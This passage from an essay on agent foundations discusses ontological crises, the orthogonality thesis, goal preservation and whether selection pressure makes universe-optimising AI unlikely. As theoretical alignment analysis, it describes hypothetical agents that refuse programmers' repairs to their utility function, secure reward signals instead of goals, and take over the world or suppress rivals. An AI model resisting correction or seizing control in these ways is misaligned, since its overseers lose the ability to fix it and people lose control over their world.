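The two approaches differ in how they treat an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Orseau and Ring treat the copy as part of the environment, and ρ predicts what both players will do for each starting program. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the two players are the same code running in two places. Supposing that the code cooperates means supposing that both players do, so the agent compares a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

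A Cartesian frame could put the copy's choice in the columns of its table. But the table would then include worlds in which the copies choose differently, which can't happen if both run the same deterministic program on the same inputs. Redrawing the boundary around both copies removes those worlds and leaves two options, one with a payoff of 2 for each copy and the other with a payoff of 1. Under Bennett's approach, the designers would have to choose a vocabulary that covers either one computer or both.

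Infra-Bayesian physicalism is the only one of the four that lets the agent change its theory of physics while giving it a goal that doesn't depend on any particular theory. However, it identifies the agent by its source code, and Bennett argues that software is just a configuration of hardware. The bridge transform partly answers this objection by defining what it means for a physical world to run a program. But the agent still prefers hypotheses that are simple in some language, and the designers have to choose that language, as they do for AIXI.

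## Do these difficulties make a universe-optimising agent unlikely?

The fact that nobody can yet write the program of a universe-optimising agent doesn't show that no such agent can exist, or that none will arise by accident. Evolution produced human beings without any theory of ontologies or bridge hypotheses, and humans have goals about the outside world and have changed much of the planet to meet them. The gaps in the theory mainly affect designers who want to be confident that their agent will have one particular goal. Showing that such agents are impossible or improbable would require a further argument that the same difficulties would stop the agent itself.

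### Science and drifting goals

Gillis (2016) makes an argument of this kind in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, which starts from how well people get through ontological crises. A few fall apart when their picture of the world collapses, but most carry on. Gillis thinks this is because people have no single, fixed utility function. A person cares about somewhat different things in the morning and in the evening, and also simulates other people's perspectives and keeps parts of them. Each of these versions of the person works separately on a new picture of the world. Some cope better than others, and they then merge again into a person whose values have shifted.

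If a mind can survive an ontological crisis only by being open to changes in its values, then any mind that can do pioneering science must be open to such changes. Gillis applies this to an AI whose abilities suddenly grow beyond human control. To get that far, it would have to discover things such as how proteins fold, or that human minds exist and how they behave. An AI with a rigid goal of making paperclips couldn't revise its ideas deeply enough to do this, so people could probably see it growing and destroy it. Gillis concludes that we can broadly rule out an AI that fills the future with paperclips.

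The weak point is the assumption that there is only one way to handle a change of ontology. Christiano suggests another possible way, in which an agent's beliefs about what a word refers to would adjust along with its physics, leaving the goal in place. Human goals have sometimes survived such changes too. Jewellers went on wanting diamonds after chemists found out that diamond is carbon. Also, not every discovery requires an ontological crisis. By 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold had become very good at predicting the shapes of folded proteins, and it is a specialised predictor with no goal about the world.

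Gillis's conclusion also applies only to agents that keep their original goal. Gillis accepts that huge classes of dangerous AI remain possible, and that a paperclip maximiser might drift into some alien goal and then consume the universe pursuing it.

### Is the goal a free addition to intelligence?

In an older forum discussion, a commenter argued that superintelligence is not the only hard part of making a paperclip maximiser, because its builders would also have to give it stable goals and a stable ontology of paperclips. Someone replied that describing a shape to copy would take only about a hundred bytes. Another reply was that shape and chemical composition are not basic terms that a new AI would already understand. If it did understand human concepts that well, its builders could just as easily give it a written description of what people want. In response, a participant wrote a recipe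 in plain English: take 10 centimetres of steel wire, 1 millimetre thick, and bend it into three half-circles at stated points. The recipe's writer added that the word "paperclip" would be enough for an AI that understood human concepts.

Another participant pointed out that people use "paperclip maximiser" for any agent that fills the universe with something arbitrary, and that the task is much easier if it doesn't matter what that thing is. The commenter who had raised the objection partly agreed. This makes the objection much less reassuring, because an agent that arises by accident needs only to end up with some workable goal, whereas a designer who wants paperclips has to do the work of specifying them.

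An agent that is wrong about its own boundary may destroy itself, as in the anvil problem, which would remove some candidates early. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of making a fatal mistake about its own hardware. It has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. It would almost certainly never reach another galaxy, but a century may be long enough to transform a planet. Making copies of itself would give it only limited protection, because the copies would share the same misunderstanding.

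Engineers would also notice a robot that kept dismantling itself, and fix or replace it. The agents that remained would handle familiar dangers well, even if they, like people, had no correct general account of how they are embedded in the world.

### Agents as tractable as their goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Arbital distinguishes two forms. The weak form is that for any goal an agent could feasibly work towards, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that it faces no difficulties beyond those of the goal itself.

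The argument for the strong form of the orthogonality thesis uses a thought experiment in which aliens pay people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips a plan would produce, or looking for plans that produce more. An agent could do the same calculations because it wanted paperclips. The thesis doesn't cover goals that nobody could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

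If physicists found something smaller than quarks, the paid workers would go on making paperclips, which suggests that a goal can survive new physics. But the workers could settle doubtful cases by asking the aliens or by watching what they pay for, and an agent with only a formula could do neither. The example is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can know what its goals mean than that any method of building such an agent would work.

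In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, except goals that are too complex for an agent to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. In one argument, he pairs a measurable goal with a reward signal for AIXI to maximise. He then imagines an AIXI-like agent, which could not itself exist, designing a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve the same goal. If the design works, the machine is possible.

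In a footnote, Armstrong sets aside the symbol grounding problem (how symbols connect to things) as it applies to measuring a goal. For a universe-optimising agent, that problem is the main difficulty. A designer that maximises a signal for diamond has reason to build a machine that secures the signal, whether or not the machine makes any diamond.

Armstrong's other arguments depend less on AIXI. He argues that anyone who denies that an efficient agent could have a certain goal must also deny that a rich human society, strongly motivated to achieve that goal, could achieve it. He thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature. A society devoted to diamond could presumably still identify it after a revolution in physics, as jewellers did on a smaller scale. If we count a society as an agent, as he does, this is a better reason than AIXI to believe that a diamond maximiser can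 exist.

Armstrong also considers an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. That AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the one that best served its goal. The oracle could replace its theory of physics repeatedly while the other AI kept its old concepts. But the ontology problem would then lie in the oracle's answers, because the oracle would have to translate its predictions into those concepts and report how much diamond there will be, rather than what a person looking through a camera would conclude.

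One objection in the discussion of *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* is that some goals can't be expressed in a world model that is too simple. For example, an agent with no concept of a neutron can't aim at diamond made only of carbon-12. This does connect goals with intelligence, but it limits which goals simple agents can have, not powerful ones.

Christiano made a more serious objection in the comments on Arbital's article. He thought the only robust argument for orthogonality concerned agents with unlimited computing power, and that nothing about efficiency followed from it. For instance, useful algorithms might naturally optimise percepts, and an agent would then have to use a constant share of its resources to redirect those algorithms towards goals about the outside world.

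A small handicap of this kind would not keep such agents from succeeding. Christiano imagined two competing projects whose productivity typically varies by a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent handicap would still have about a 48 per cent chance of being more productive. He also expected that if orthogonality failed, the failure would be more likely to rule out human values as an agent's goal than paperclips.

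### Would the agent preserve its goal?

An agent has a reason to keep its goal when it modifies itself. In Arbital's example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, because he doesn't want people killed and expects he would kill them if he took it. A diamond maximiser would likewise refuse to become a paperclip maximiser, since it would then make less diamond.

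This works only if the agent judges every change by its present utility function. Suppose that function scores the agent's expected future at 5, and someone offers the agent a new function that scores every outcome at 1,000. The agent would accept if it scored each future with the function it would have in that future. It should instead score both futures with its present function, which might score the future under the new function at 0.

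After an ontological crisis, an agent's present utility function may be unable to rank its possible replacements. Suppose a diamond maximiser's function takes plain atoms as input, and the agent then learns about neutrons. It could replace the function with one that counts every carbon isotope or with one that counts only carbon-12. The old function is undefined for outcomes described in terms of nuclei, so it can't rank the two. To translate those outcomes back into plain atoms, the agent must already have decided whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. There is no agreed standard for which replacement is the same goal, so wanting to preserve the goal doesn't help the agent choose.

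Goal preservation can even protect a mistake. The agent that is almost certain of quantum physics but gives all quantum worlds the same utility prefers sending a strange signal to building diamond factories. If its programmers offered to repair its utility function so that it would build the factories, it would refuse for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill, because its present function ranks the factories below the signal.

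A sceptic in the comments on Arbital's article asked whether an agent could maximise phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning objects release. The reply was that phlogiston and paperclips are probably no different in this respect. It cited AIXI-atomic, which keeps acting for the sake of the few hypotheses in which its goal still applies. A goal about something that doesn't exist can therefore still drive a powerful agent, though the agent's behaviour would be hard to predict.

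Once the agent adopts a function that applies to its new model, it again has a reason to preserve its goal and will defend whatever function it chose. Suppose the new function still requires each atom to bond to four others of its own kind but no longer requires six protons. Silicon crystals meet this requirement, and silicon is far more common than carbon in the Earth's crust, so the agent might convert the crust into silicon crystal. Its programmers would then have made a universe-optimising agent despite failing to specify diamond.

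Arbital accepts that the strong form of the thesis would be in doubt if agents had special difficulty preserving every goal except, say, kindness to all sapient life. Ontological crises favour goals about percepts, which an agent can still recognise after its model of physics changes, but they don't favour kindness, because "person" is harder to redefine than "carbon". The article reports, with some doubt about whether it quotes him correctly, that Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some goals can remain stable in powerful agents that reflect on themselves, for example because training can adequately supervise only goals about sense data. This seems to be the most direct theoretical reason to doubt that universe-optimising agents are likely, although an agent with a goal about percepts may still take over much of the world to protect its source of reward.

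### Selection pressure

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people exaggerate the chance of hostile AI because they move from the claim that intelligence can go with any goal to the claim that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated in practice. A 2026 forum post, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, disputes the practical claim. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't make an agent moral, but argues that realistic training, self-modification and competition are unlikely to produce an agent that keeps such a simple goal.

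Part of the argument is that a paperclip maximiser would be at a disadvantage against agents that valued intelligence and open options for their own sake. It would have to keep translating between its latest physics and a human-scale idea of bent wire, refuse changes that made its motives more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals without these burdens. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, and similarly argues that AIs without the overhead of making useless paperclips would eventually displace those that make them.

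A paperclip maximiser could postpone making paperclips and do science in the meantime, so its main extra burden would be maintaining its goal. The post doesn't estimate how large this burden would be. If it reduced the agent's annual growth from 10 to 9.9 per cent, a rival that started out equal and kept growing at 10 per cent would be less than 1 per cent larger after ten years, but about 2.5 times as large after a thousand. Selection of this strength would matter only if the competition lasted a long time.

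Some of the resulting debate was about wording. One commenter said that the thesis concerns what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build in a universe without competitors, and that competition obviously produces some goals more often than others. Another objected to the post's suggestion that a reflective agent would abandon its goal on noticing that training had produced it by accident, since people know that evolution shaped their values and still care about them. This objection seems right, because how hard a goal is to pursue doesn't depend on where it came from.

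Selection may also favour less intelligence. Thinking uses energy, so one commenter suggested that the winners might be simple probes that copy themselves and consume whatever they reach, like locusts. If they won, they would transform the universe with hardly any model of it. A defender of the post answered that intelligence also brings in resources, and that the winning side in a conflict would combine several kinds of mind, some of them very intelligent.

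*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats a singleton, a single agent that controls everything, as the strongest objection, since a paperclip maximiser might win once and then suppress every rival. The post replies that the maximiser would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and guard against threats it couldn't fully predict, so the pressure towards greater intelligence would continue. But an agent can become more intelligent to protect its goal, so this pressure alone gives it no reason to change that goal.

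The post lists observations that would count against its view, including capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes of ontology, and agents with narrow targets that regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence. It reports no experiments on either. Even if its argument is correct, the expected winner is an agent that uses the stars to gain more capacity, which would still be a universe-optimising agent, but with a different goal.

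### Avoiding the problem in practice

Arbital's article on ontology identification lists it among the problems "more likely to be averted in practice". Its reasons apply to what it calls genies, AIs that carry out orders. If programmers could read the changes to such an AI's model of the world as fast as it made them, they could update its goal to match. They might also write a program to do this, if most routine changes left some levels of the model intact or came with a defined relation between the old model and the new. The easiest case would be an AI that used known algorithms and didn't improve itself. Its programmers might know that its way of representing the world wouldn't change suddenly, and it might accept correction while they worked out what had changed.

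Few of these conditions would hold for an agent that redesigned itself, went beyond its programmers' physics and acted in places they could never visit. So the remark gives some hope for limited, supervised AIs, but no reason to think a universe-optimising agent unlikely. It may even be a slight reason to think one more likely, because builders who can manage the problem step by step can keep making more capable agents without ever solving it.
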